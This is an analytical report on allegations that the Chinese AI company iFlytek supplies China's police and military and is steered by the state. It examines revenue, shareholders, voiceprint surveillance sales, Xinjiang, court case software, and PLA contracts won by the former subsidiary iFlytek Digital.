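# iFlytek and the allegations of ties to China's military and security services

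## What is iFlytek, and what is it accused of?

iFlytek (科大讯飞, Keda Xunfei) is a Chinese artificial intelligence company with its headquarters in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Liu Qingfeng and a group of colleagues from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) founded it in 1999 to sell speech technology; "Keda" is the everyday short form of the university's name. Its shares have traded in Shenzhen since 2008, and Liu still chairs the company. Speech recognition remains its speciality, but it now also sells classroom systems, medical software, translation devices and a family of large language models called Spark, which it launched in May 2023.

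Since 2017, human rights groups, journalists and think tanks have made three accusations against iFlytek: that it supplies China's police, that it or companies close to it supply the armed forces, and that the Chinese state steers it. These claims are separate, though people often conflate them. A document that settles one may have no bearing on the other two.

### What it sells

iFlytek took in 27.1 billion yuan in 2025 (about $3.8 billion), 16% more than the year before. Less than 2% of that came from outside China. The breakdown below comes from 科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report that the company published under its Chinese name in April 2026, with a few small lines merged.

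| Business line | 2025 revenue (billion yuan) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.97 | 33.1% |
| Open platform for outside developers | 6.09 | 22.5% |
| "Smart city" (government IT, courts, prosecutors and related work) | 3.57 | 13.2% |
| Consumer devices | 2.18 | 8.1% |
| Services for telephone operators | 1.94 | 7.1% |
| Cars | 1.24 | 4.6% |
| Mobile apps and services | 0.98 | 3.6% |
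| Health | 0.86 | 3.2% |
| AI for large companies | 0.86 | 3.2% |
| Other | 0.42 | 1.6% |

The iFlytek business line most relevant here is part of its "smart city" business. The company calls it *zhengfa* ("political and legal"), a Chinese administrative term that covers courts, prosecutors, police and justice departments. It brought in 713 million yuan in 2025, or 2.6% of revenue, slightly less than in 2024. The work iFlytek describes under this heading is for courts and prosecutors. It includes a litigation hotline built with the Supreme People's Court and case-handling software that prosecutors in Anhui use in more than 90% of their cases. iFlytek gives no separate figure for the police.

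The 2.6% may not include all of iFlytek's police business. Under education, the company reports winning a contract for the exam that police officers take for an advanced law-enforcement qualification, a project of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. Although an exam system is not surveillance, the contract shows that iFlytek sorts its revenue by product, so a police customer can appear under almost any heading.

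iFlytek's total revenue from government customers fell by 2.65% in the first half of 2026. In its half-year report, the company attributed the fall to a deliberate retreat from traditional project work (科大讯飞, 2026).

### Who owns it

No shareholder owns a majority of iFlytek. The largest is China Mobile, the state-owned telephone operator, which became a strategic investor through a private share sale in 2013. It held 10.01% at the end of 2023, according to a filing by 科大讯飞 (2024), and 9.65% at the end of June 2026. China Mobile kept the same 231.8 million shares throughout the first half of 2026, but its percentage fell because iFlytek issued new stock that April.

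Two more state holders were among the ten largest shareholders in June 2026. USTC's asset management company held 2.16%, after selling about 23 million shares during 2025, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund held 0.80%. The three state holders together bring state ownership to at least 12.6%, since there may be smaller state shareholders outside the top ten.

Liu owns 5.34% of iFlytek directly and another 2.67% through a company he controls. In 2016 and 2019, fourteen colleagues also gave him the rights to vote their shares, propose motions and nominate candidates for as long as they keep the stock. Two of them were among the ten largest shareholders in June 2026, with 0.86% and 0.76%. Including their shares, Liu controls 9.63% of the votes, almost the same as China Mobile. That total excludes any shares the other twelve still hold.

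iFlytek accordingly names Liu as its "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities rules for whoever has effective control of a company, and reports no controlling shareholder. Two years earlier, in its April 2024 filing, it described the asset company of USTC, a public university under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as "one of" its actual controllers. iFlytek reported no change of controller during 2025, so either the university's role ended between that filing and the start of 2025, or the 2024 wording was left over from an older arrangement. It is unclear from the two filings which explanation is correct.

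### What a minority state holding gives the state

China Mobile's tenth of the shares lets it vote, propose motions at shareholders' meetings and help elect the board, but does not give it control of the company. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for the biggest decisions, such as mergers or changes to the company's charter, so blocking one takes more than a third. The three large state shareholders together fall well short of that unless turnout is very low. iFlytek classes China Mobile as an investor with "significant influence", an accounting term for a shareholder that can take part in decisions without controlling them.

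China Mobile also has leverage over iFlytek as a customer. It and its subsidiaries bought 1.13 billion yuan of goods and services from iFlytek in 2025, or 4.2% of iFlytek's revenue, which made the group its third-largest buyer.

iFlytek booked 636 million yuan of government grants as one-off income in 2025, up from 419 million in 2024 and 404 million in 2023. The 2025 grants were only a little over 2% of revenue but were large relative to net profit, which was 839 million yuan, or 264 million without grants and other one-off items. The full amount of grants is probably higher, because the 636 million excludes recurring grants tied to ordinary business. "Other income", a broader category in which Chinese companies normally book grants and tax rebates, came to 1.38 billion yuan. iFlytek attributes the year's increase in subsidies to its work on "major projects" and points out that it paid more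 than 1.6 billion yuan in tax.

iFlytek has since become more dependent on government grants. *科大讯飞Q3营收增长接近8%，高研发投入下扣非仍亏损* (吕, 2026), an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the company made a net profit of about 22 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, with the help of 471 million in grants. Without one-off items, which also included large gains on investments, it would have lost 763 million. A government that pays grants on this scale can influence a company, but the accounts don't show whether it has used them to tell iFlytek what to build.

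### Military-civil fusion

Much of the suspicion about Chinese technology companies starts from military-civil fusion (军民融合), a policy of joining civilian and defence industry and research so that China's armed forces can draw on civilian technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traces the policy to Deng Xiaoping's "civil-military integration" of 1978. That earlier policy mostly encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, partly to help the economy and partly to make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007. Under Xi Jinping the policy became a central part of the defence agenda, with the aim of an "integrated national strategic system". In practice this has meant moving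 technology from civilian laboratories to the military and opening defence procurement to civilian bidders, though McFaul and colleagues judge the results of the procurement reforms to be mixed. Officials have used the phrase less often in public in recent years, for reasons that are unclear, but the goals seem not to have changed.

The policy describes what the state wants from civilian industry as a whole. It does not make every technology company a military supplier, and operating in a favoured sector is not evidence that a company has sold anything to the armed forces.

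iFlytek does have one direct connection to the policy, through its shareholders. When it raised 4.0 billion yuan from fourteen investors in April 2026, one of the buyers was the second phase of the National Military-Civil Fusion Industry Investment Fund, as 科大讯飞 disclosed in the half-year report. The company did not give the size of the purchase there, but the register allows a rough upper limit. The fund was not among the ten largest holders at the end of June, so (assuming it holds the shares in its own name) it had less than the 0.76% of the tenth. At the issue price that is at most about 810 million yuan. iFlytek earmarked the money from the sale for an education model, a computing platform and working capital. The purchase is decent evidence that a fund with a military-civil mandate thought iFlytek a suitable investment. It is not evidence of a military contract.

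### Police, intelligence service and armed forces

"China's security services" is a phrase that covers at least three kinds of customer, with different masters and different habits of disclosure.

The police belong to the Ministry of Public Security, a civilian ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet. Provincial, city and county bureaus do much of the buying. They call for bids much as a school district or a hospital would, and many of these calls are public. Voiceprint matching is an obvious product for a speech company to offer them. The software uses a voiceprint, a stored numerical profile of a person's voice, to recognise that person in a recording or a call.

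The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service and handles espionage abroad and counter-intelligence at home. It publishes very little about its purchases, so failing to find a contract between it and iFlytek is weak evidence that none exists, and no reason to assume that one does.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, takes its orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. It publishes information about some of its procurement, but not the classified part. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security, has also answered solely to the Central Military Commission since 2018, so a contract with it would not be a contract with the ordinary police.

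The accusations are easy to conflate, partly because the same speech model could in principle serve all of these customers. But they raise different concerns. Sales to police mainly affect the privacy and liberty of people in China, while sales to the military mainly affect the balance of power between China and other states. The US also has separate lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that may receive US-origin goods and technology only under a licence, and they can be listed on human rights grounds as well as military ones. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list covers only "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States.

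### What would count as evidence

Tenders and award notices are the best documentary evidence of sales to the police. A tender is a public call for bids that usually describes what the buyer wants in some technical detail. An award notice publicly names the winner of a government or military contract and often gives the price. A matching pair is strong evidence of a sale, but it doesn't show whether the system worked, how long it ran or what officers did with it. Establishing that requires testimony, leaked files or the police's own accounts. Company brochures are weaker evidence because companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate in them.

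The claim about military sales relies on the same types of document, but with larger gaps. McFaul and colleagues, who work from PLA award notices, warn that a collection of public notices almost certainly understates what the military buys, and that the notices describe the technology in less detail than the original calls for bids. They also call Chinese corporate structures "notoriously opaque", and had to rely largely on what companies disclose about their own parent organisations. This matters here because the military allegation centres on iFlytek Digital (合肥讯飞数码科技有限公司), which was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021 and has since been a separate company linked to iFlytek executives. Judging how far a contract awarded to iFlytek Digital reflects on iFlytek itself therefore requires company registration records as well as the award notice.

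State direction is the hardest of the three to document. Share registers show who can vote, while grant agreements would show what the state expects for its money, and laboratory charters would show who sets the research programme and appoints the director. iFlytek has built two national research centres on the state's behalf, one for "cognitive intelligence" and one for speech and language processing. 科大讯飞 also lists Liu as head of the national speech laboratory and as a deputy to five successive National People's Congresses, China's legislature. The company calls itself part of the "national team" in AI, and writes of working with the equipment maker Huawei to "plant red flags" around the world with their models. Companies talk this way when they want officials and investors to see them as allies of the state. This language is evidence of alignment, but showing direction would take a record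 of an official body instructing iFlytek to do something or overruling its management.

iFlytek could have ties to the state even if the state owned no shares in it. McFaul and colleagues expect many suppliers that report no state ownership to have "indirect, informal, or obfuscated ties to the state".

The main outside assessments of iFlytek, in order of date:

- October 2017: Human Rights Watch, on police collection of voice samples.
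- October 2019: the US Commerce Department, in its first Entity List decision on iFlytek.
- November 2019: the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), on Chinese AI and surveillance companies.
- September 2025: McFaul and colleagues at CSET, on the PLA's suppliers of AI.

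## What is the evidence that iFlytek works for China's police?

iFlytek has sold voiceprint equipment to Chinese police. One of its subsidiaries appears in procurement documents as a supplier to 25 police departments, eight of those departments confirmed to a reporter that they had used the technology, and iFlytek has itself advertised its police work. The evidence is thinner on two more serious claims: that police in Xinjiang used its equipment on Uyghurs, and that its software picks out voices in live phone calls. Most of the evidence is also old, dating from 2012 to 2018.

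### How voiceprint surveillance works

Speech recognition works out what someone said. Voiceprint matching, which engineers call speaker recognition, works out who said it.

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York, reported in October 2017 that Chinese police often take voice samples in the same session as fingerprints, palm prints, photographs, urine and DNA.

Software then turns the recording into a voiceprint. A typical system cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how the sound energy spreads across frequencies, which depends partly on the size and shape of the speaker's throat, mouth and nose. A model reduces these measurements to a fixed-length list of numbers. The police file the result under the person's identity number, which links it to any other information they hold on that person, such as ethnicity, home address and hotel stays.

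To identify an unknown voice, the system makes a voiceprint from the recording and scores how similar it is to each stored one. One common score is the cosine of the angle between the two voiceprints, treated as vectors *a* and *b*. It equals *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|) and is close to 1 for very similar voices. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Police can run the comparison after a crime, on a recording such as a ransom call, or on phone calls as they happen.

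Each of these steps can introduce errors. People sound different when they are upset or ill, and a voice recorded in a quiet police station differs from the same voice on a bad phone line. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the police want but also flags more innocent people.

The number of comparisons matters even more. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. Police in Anhui had collected 70,000 voiceprints by 2015, so checking one recording against all of them would produce about seven false matches. Scanning a million calls for one wanted voice would produce about 100 false alerts. If the wanted person made ten of those calls and the system detected all ten, about 91% of the alerts would be wrong.

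That is tolerable if officers treat a match as a lead to check, but dangerous if they treat it as proof. The danger is greater in China, where Human Rights Watch put the conviction rate above 99% and found that suspects have few ways to get a mistake corrected. The group asked companies to enter their police systems in public accuracy tests that include minority languages.

### Sales to police departments

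The best evidence of sales comes from *Risky partner*, a Reuters investigation (Harney 2019). In government procurement databases, Harney found 31 documents from 2014 to 2018 that listed iFlytek Intelligent Information Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary, as a supplier of voiceprint products or services. The customers were 25 police departments, mostly in Anhui, and the Ministry of Public Security. These figures exclude a document from Xinjiang, discussed below.

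Reuters then contacted the customers. The ministry confirmed that it had used the technology or still did. The 25 departments answered as follows:

| Response | Departments |
|---|---|
| Confirmed past or current use | 8 |
| Could not be reached, or passed the request to an office that could not be reached | 9 |
| Unaware of such a contract, or unclear about it | 5 |
| Declined to comment | 3 |

No department in this tally flatly denied buying from iFlytek. Five did not know about a contract, but that is weak evidence against the documents, since the person who answers a police station's phone may well not know what it bought four years earlier. Gao Kang, an official in Jixi County, Anhui, gave the most detail. He said his department bought iFlytek collection equipment in 2015 and was still using it in 2019 on everyone who entered its case-processing area under suspicion of a crime or a lesser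 offence.

iFlytek declined to discuss its business with security agencies, in Xinjiang or anywhere else in China. A representative did tell Harney that "some of the cooperation and content relates to security matters", and called iFlytek a "socially responsible company". The first remark is ambiguous. It could be an admission that iFlytek does security work or just a reason for not talking about it. Either way it isn't a denial, and with eight departments and a ministry confirming, a denial would have been hard to sustain.

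These documents mostly concern equipment for collecting voices. They show that iFlytek helped police build up a stock of voiceprints, but they contain little about what the police did with them.

### The national database and the ministry's laboratory

The Ministry of Public Security began building a national voiceprint database in 2012 and chose Anhui, iFlytek's home province, as a pilot. In 2014 the provincial police ordered their bureaus to speed up the work, and Human Rights Watch found tenders for voiceprint collection systems from bureaus across the province. But the database was small compared with other national police databases, which held more than a billion faces and DNA samples from 40 million people.

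Much of what is known about iFlytek's role comes from its own website, which Human Rights Watch read in 2017. The company said there that it had helped the ministry build the national database. It also said that it had set up a ministry-level "key laboratory" for intelligent voice technology with the ministry's forensics centre, and that the laboratory had "helped solve cases" in Anhui, Gansu, Tibet and Xinjiang.

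The phrase "helped solve cases" is vague, but the claim about the laboratory is harder to dismiss, because a company that depends on government customers would risk a lot by falsely claiming to have a joint laboratory with the ministry.

iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, also lobbied for the database in public. At the 2014 session of the National People's Congress, Liu urged the authorities to use big data against terrorism and "speed up the construction of the voice pattern database". He was asking the state to expand a programme that his company supplied. That looks more like a vendor seeking business than a company acting under orders, though the two can go together.

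Police also collected voiceprints from people not suspected of serious crimes. Human Rights Watch found that a police station in Xuancheng, Anhui, took voiceprints and blood from migrant workers to keep track of the migrant population. Police in Zhengzhou, in central China, reported collecting voiceprints from Uyghur migrants. In another Anhui county, officers took voiceprints from three women suspected of sex work. Two of them faced only administrative penalties, for which Chinese law at the time did not authorise biometric collection. Human Rights Watch did not identify the maker of the equipment in these cases. The two in Anhui may well have involved iFlytek, given its position there, but that is an inference.

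Human Rights Watch wrote to iFlytek on 2 August 2017 to ask about its business with the ministry and the monitoring system on its website, and whether it had a human rights policy. iFlytek had not replied when the group published its findings in October.

### Listening to phone calls

A system that scans live calls can search for a person among everyone on the network. This makes it a much more powerful surveillance tool than one police use to check recordings after a crime, which needs a suspect recording to start from.

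The main evidence that iFlytek built a phone surveillance system is a February 2017 article in The Paper, a Chinese news site. The article has since disappeared from the web inside China, but China Digital Times, a website based abroad, kept a copy. According to Human Rights Watch's account of the article, a woman in Huainan, Anhui, was on the phone with a swindler who was talking her through a money transfer. The system, which iFlytek and an unnamed local telephone company had installed, recognised the swindler's voice and alerted the police, who cut off the call.

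iFlytek's own marketing is consistent with this. On its website it took credit for the country's first "mass automated voice recognition and monitoring system", and it advertised "keyword spotting", software that listens for chosen words, for both "public security" and "national defense". The site did not explain which words or which threats it had in mind. In a patent filed in August 2013, the company described a way to find audio clips that recur in phone traffic or online. It suggested using this to catch illegal recordings as they spread and to monitor public opinion.

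Fraud is a real problem in China and police reasonably want to stop it, but they can use the same system to look for any voice they load into it. Chinese media reports cited by Human Rights Watch say officials also intended the technology for counterterrorism and "stability maintenance", a term that sometimes covers the suppression of peaceful dissent. Chinese law let police tap the phones of suspects in serious cases with a supervisor's approval and no court warrant.

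It is unclear how far this went beyond a pilot. A speech recognition expert told Human Rights Watch that a system in 2017 could search for one voice on at most 50 phone lines at once. That is far from mass surveillance, but computing has become so much cheaper since then that the limit probably no longer holds. The patent describes what iFlytek's engineers had thought of and is not evidence that police installed it.

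A related fear is that iFlytek's consumer apps supply data to the police. The company claimed 890 million users in 2017, and its privacy statement reserved the right to disclose personal information when government departments demanded it. China's Cybersecurity Law also obliges companies to give security agencies "technical support". iFlytek could therefore hand over users' voice data, and might have little choice if asked. It is not known whether it has done so, and Human Rights Watch did not claim that it had.

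### Xinjiang

In 2016 police bureaus in Xinjiang, the far western region of China where most Uyghurs live, began buying voiceprint collection systems after an official notice called for collecting facial portraits, voiceprints and DNA together. Human Rights Watch cites a local police station's report that front-line officers had monthly quotas for biometric collection. Passport applicants had to give a voice sample. An office that manages migrants in the city of Bole counted 14 new voiceprint systems in its annual report.

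Human Rights Watch named iFlytek as the designated supplier of systems that Xinjiang police had bought. Harney cited a document in which the public security bureau of Kashgar, a largely Uyghur city, listed iFlytek Intelligent Information Technology on 13 May 2016 as the sole supplier of 25 voiceprint collection systems. Neither iFlytek nor the Xinjiang authorities would say whether the company had delivered them. Police don't usually name a sole supplier for equipment they don't intend to buy, so delivery seems more likely than not.

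Testimony shows that police in Xinjiang recorded people's voices. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Harney that she and a colleague had interviewed people from the region in May 2018. Police had taken the interviewees to a station and had them sing, tell a story or read aloud from a newspaper while a machine apparently recorded them. iFlytek declined to comment when Reuters asked whether the machine was one of its products. The documents tie iFlytek to a purchase, but there is no evidence connecting a particular iFlytek machine to a particular person.

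The other Xinjiang document concerns prisons. On 3 May 2017 a subsidiary called Xinjiang iFlytek signed a "strategic cooperation framework agreement" with the region's prison administration, according to a post on an iFlytek company blog three days later. The agreement covered interpreting and translating speech and judicial documents. Prisons with Uyghur-speaking inmates need translation, but it would also let Chinese-speaking guards follow conversations in Uyghur, a language for which iFlytek said it could build AI systems. Framework agreements of this kind usually commit neither side to a purchase, so the post is better evidence that iFlytek was willing to work with the prisons than that they used any of its systems. The prison bureau did not answer Reuters' questions about the agreement.

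### Case files, arrests and sentencing

More recent evidence concerns software that handles criminal cases. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes iFlytek as a major provider of systems based on large language models to China's criminal justice system.

Their main example is Shanghai's "206 System", which iFlytek developed. In 2017, the Communist Party commission that oversees courts, prosecutors and police assigned Shanghai to build a case-management system, which the city launched in 2019. It combines case data from all three. Some of its functions could make trials fairer, such as recording how officers gathered evidence and checking whether that evidence is complete. iFlytek was promoting this kind of software by early 2018, when its vice-president, Jiang Tao, said a platform could tell "within a second"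 whether the evidence in a case was complete, TechNode (2018) reported. The platform would then find the most similar earlier case and suggest a charge, a sentence and a fine to the judge.

The 206 System can also assess whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how much "social danger" he or she poses. Ryan and colleagues base this description on a 2019 note by Huaxin Securities, a Chinese stockbroker. Brokers' notes tend to repeat what companies tell investors, so this is not an ideal source. They also cite stronger evidence from two academics, Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, who had insider access to the system, with data from 2018 to 2021. Wu and Lin found that it weighed more than 50 variables in decisions on arrest, bail and release, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but not what data it was trained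 on or how accurate it was.

iFlytek still had this business in August 2025, when a contract notice showed Shanghai's High People's Court paying an iFlytek subsidiary, iFlytek Zhiyuan, to maintain the system. The company also built a case-handling system that prosecutors in Anhui launched in April 2025. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies were using its Spark language model, 28 of them courts.

Most of these customers are courts and prosecutors, so the contracts do not show sales to police. But police case files feed into the 206 System, and a government report from March 2025 briefly mentions a "206 System" at the public security bureau in the city of Bengbu, Anhui. Apart from the police exam contract in iFlytek's accounts, that mention is the most recent sign of a police bureau using the company's products.

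Ryan and colleagues also write that the government has used iFlytek's technology extensively for mass surveillance. This claim is not new, and they cite a 2020 *Wired* article, the Huaxin note and a 2019 ASPI report for it. For the statement that prisons use iFlytek's technology, they cite an announcement by another company, Huating Technology, that it had agreed to cooperate with iFlytek.

### How much weight ASPI's reports can bear

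The 2019 report is part of "Mapping China's Technology Giants", a public database that ASPI started that April. ASPI's researchers log each part of a company's presence abroad, such as a data centre, research laboratory or surveillance project, as a separate entry. By June 2021 the database held more than 3,800 entries on 27 companies, with up to 15 categories of data for each, according to *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021), an article on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist. JD Supra, a legal news service, noted that every data point links to further information, so readers can check it.

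ASPI's map has little bearing on policing inside China because it counts business overseas. ASPI covers conduct at home in its written company briefs, which have sections on activities in Xinjiang and links to the party-state. *Mapping more of China's tech giants*, by Cave, Ryan and Xu, added iFlytek and ten others to the database in November 2019. Its summary calls iFlytek "a partially state-owned speech recognition company" and says the report has previously unpublished evidence about some companies in Xinjiang, giving ByteDance and Huawei as examples. Human Rights Watch and Reuters had already published the main documents on iFlytek by then. The summary also accuses some of the companies of hiding their work in Xinjiang, even from foreign parliaments, but it doesn't name iFlytek as one of them.

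Chinese officials and some critics in Australia say ASPI is too hawkish on China and too close to its funders, who have included Australia's defence department, the US State Department and arms manufacturers. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for *The party's AI*. ASPI says in that study that it names its funders and "remains independent in the content of the research and in all editorial judgements".

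The criticism of ASPI's funding and outlook does not weaken evidence such as a court's maintenance contract. Funding and outlook are more likely to affect which companies ASPI studies and how it summarizes its findings, so a phrase like "extensively used" for mass surveillance deserves more caution than the contract. Ryan and colleagues themselves warn that Chinese officials and vendors have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and say they did not examine such claims in detail.

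There is also some overlap between the people making the allegations. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who described the Xinjiang interviews to Reuters, was an outside reviewer of *The party's AI*, and Fergus Ryan worked on both ASPI reports. Agreement between Human Rights Watch and ASPI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate investigations would be. Reuters's phone calls to the buyers remain the most independent check on the police sales.

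## What is the evidence that iFlytek supplies China's military?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has bought AI systems from iFlytek Digital, which iFlytek used to own. The PLA's own award notices from 2023 and 2024 document this well. The evidence that iFlytek itself supplies the PLA is much weaker and depends mostly on how close the two companies still are.

### Claims before 2025

The early evidence shows that iFlytek wanted military customers, but not that it had any. The company's website, which Human Rights Watch read in 2017, advertised its keyword-spotting software for "national defense" as well as for public security.

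Researchers also established that the PLA was buying the kind of technology iFlytek makes. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of contracts from April to November 2020, found that about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts concerned AI or autonomy, and estimated that the PLA was likely spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The main uses included intelligence analysis and information warfare, and speech recognition and translation are useful for both. This made iFlytek a plausible supplier, but it is only weak evidence that the company won a contract.

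"'The Disappearance' of iFlytek Digital," an article published in May 2021, provided a more specific lead. McFaul and colleagues later cited it as their source on who owned the company.

### The CSET study

In September 2025 McFaul and colleagues published an analysis of 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and large language models, used the models to extract the winner, bidders and price from each, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers anything that supports the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from language models and drones to virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems.

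At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won one or more. The study examines the 338 that won at least two and sorts them into three categories. One category, "nontraditional vendors", consists of companies that do not report being state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Total stated value | Average value | Contracts without a stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
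| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts. No other nontraditional vendor won that many, and the drone maker Chengdu JOUAV, also near the top of the category, won 12.

One of the 20 was for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System", another was for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", and others involved data processing and analysis. The Chinese titles of the first two begin with 某 ("a certain"), a common way of leaving out details, and are too vague to show how the systems would be used. A speech and translation system could help officers talk to foreign counterparts at an exercise, or help an intelligence unit work through intercepted radio traffic. Decision support could mean anything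 from planning deliveries to choosing targets.

This is good evidence of military sales, because it comes from the buyer. Besides its reliance on public notices and self-reported ownership, it has some further gaps, most of which McFaul and colleagues spell out themselves:

- A batch of notices from January to April 2023 is missing.
- Just over a quarter of the notices give no price.
- They did not classify organisations with a single contract, so one award to iFlytek itself could have escaped notice.

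The stated prices total $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. That is roughly a sixth of the earlier CSET study's minimum estimate of $1.6 billion a year. The two figures come from different years and methods, but the gap suggests that most of the PLA's spending on AI does not appear in notices like these.

### How much the contracts may be worth

Twenty contracts at the nontraditional vendors' average of $170,048 would total about $3.4 million over two years, though the real values may be quite different.

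iFlytek's revenue in 2025 was about $3.8 billion, so $1.7 million a year would equal less than 0.05% of it. The answer stays small under more generous assumptions. PIESAT, a satellite-data company, won $572,622 for a "Big Data Analysis and Artificial Intelligence Application System", which sounds closer to iFlytek Digital's work than a typical drone contract does. At that price the 20 contracts would be worth $11.5 million, or about 0.15% of iFlytek's revenue per year. And this is a comparison of size only. iFlytek no longer owned iFlytek Digital by then, so the money would not have counted as iFlytek's revenue at all.

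China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defence conglomerate, won 90 contracts in the same period. At the average contract value for state-owned companies, these would be worth about $67 million, roughly twenty times the figure for iFlytek Digital. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to a parent company wherever the subsidiary named one, and CETC has hundreds of subsidiaries. Still, iFlytek Digital looks like a minor supplier next to the big state groups, even though it leads its own category.

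Price is a poor guide to military usefulness, though. Software that helps a few analysts get through ten times as much intercepted speech could matter a lot even if it were cheap. Public contracts can also lead to work that never becomes public. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on open tenders may get access to invitation-only and sole-source contracts.

### How iFlytek and iFlytek Digital separated

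In a footnote, McFaul and colleagues write that iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, that iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, and that iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group.

iFlytek's filings put the separation earlier. 科大讯飞's *财务报表附注* (2021), the notes to its audited accounts for 2020, list the parent company's investment in iFlytek Digital at 62.7 million yuan at the start of that year and zero at the end. 科大讯飞's *财务报表附注* (2022), the notes for the following year, don't include iFlytek Digital among the subsidiaries that left the group in 2021. The 2021 date may simply reflect when outsiders noticed.

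The 62.7 million yuan is the investment's book value, and the sale price could have been higher or lower. The 2021 notes also record 45.1 million yuan received that year for subsidiaries sold earlier. Some or all of this could be payment for iFlytek Digital, but the notes do not name the subsidiaries. The group booked a net loss of 4.8 million yuan across all the long-term shareholdings it disposed of in 2020, so it probably did not make a large profit on iFlytek Digital unless losses on the others offset it.

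The two companies continued to trade with each other. In 2020 iFlytek bought 28.6 million yuan of goods and services from iFlytek Digital and sold it 6.8 million yuan's worth, all at market prices, according to 科大讯飞. These figures presumably cover only the months after the separation, because dealings within a group cancel out in its consolidated accounts. iFlytek's purchases came to about $4 million, more than the illustrative value of two years of PLA contracts, which made it a substantial customer of its former subsidiary. But the accounts don't describe the goods, so they don't show whether iFlytek was supplying speech technology that iFlytek Digital could build into military systems, which is the most important question here.

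iFlytek and iFlytek Digital also had a minor link through staff. In an April 2021 reply to China's securities regulator, iFlytek described the owners of Yanzhi Technology, a company in which its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, held 75.5%. A partnership made up mostly of iFlytek employees owned another 1.8%. Four of its 49 limited partners worked for iFlytek Digital, which iFlytek called a "former controlled subsidiary". The partnership paid for its stake in March 2020, so the four may have joined while their employer still belonged to iFlytek. Their membership doesn't show who owns iFlytek Digital.

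The ownership claim in CSET's footnote is the most important one here, but it relies on an article from May 2021, while the PLA contracts date from 2023 and 2024. Ownership could have changed by then, so company registration records from those two years would be better evidence. If the same executives still owned the company, they had a personal interest in its sales to the PLA, even though iFlytek's other shareholders did not.

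The US put iFlytek on the Entity List in October 2019, and iFlytek Digital was out of the group by the end of 2020. A sale to insiders would suit a company that wanted to move military work off its books while keeping ties to it, but it would equally suit managers who thought the business promising and wanted to own it. The timing looks suspicious, but on its own it is weak evidence for either explanation. Either way, outsiders lose information, because a private company does not have to publish accounts as detailed as a listed company's.

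If iFlytek Digital was already selling to the PLA in 2019, before it left iFlytek, then iFlytek was a military supplier through a subsidiary it controlled. The CSET notices begin in 2023, so they can't show whether those earlier sales took place.

### How "iFlytek Digital" became "iFlytek"

Some press accounts dropped the distinction. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) gave "iFlytek, which makes speech translation apps" as an example of the nontraditional vendors that CSET had found. Daily Security Review's *China Is Blurring the Lines Between Civilian AI and Military Power* likewise attributed multiple PLA contracts to "iFlytek", citing the news outlet The Epoch Times.

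The shorter name changes the claim, because a reader of these articles would conclude that a listed company whose largest shareholder is state-owned had won the contracts. Such a company might not belong in CSET's category of suppliers that report no state ownership. One could defend the shorthand by saying that the same people are behind both companies, but that is an argument about ownership and influence, and it doesn't appear in either article.

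Defense One also drew a conclusion about motive that the study does not support. McFaul and colleagues had found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions, which Defense One took to mean that "China is working to trick consumers around the world" into buying products that strengthen its military. But Washington decides which companies to sanction, so the absence of US sanctions is very little evidence of what Beijing intends. iFlytek is an especially poor example, since it had been on the Entity List for almost six years.

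### Do the contracts show that military-civil fusion is working?

iFlytek Digital's contracts look like just what military-civil fusion is meant to produce. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US* takes the CSET data this way, and describes fusion as a "full-scale armament policy".

This view has reasonable support. State-owned companies used to win the overwhelming majority of the PLA's contracts. In the CSET data, nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. They won 61% of the contracts for which they were named as bidders, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises. The real success rates are lower because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, soon after the procurement reforms began.

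The PLA also seems to want such suppliers. CSET's follow-up study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, found the PLA's requests for proposals surprisingly explicit about sensitive capabilities. It concluded that the PLA probably includes this detail to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry.

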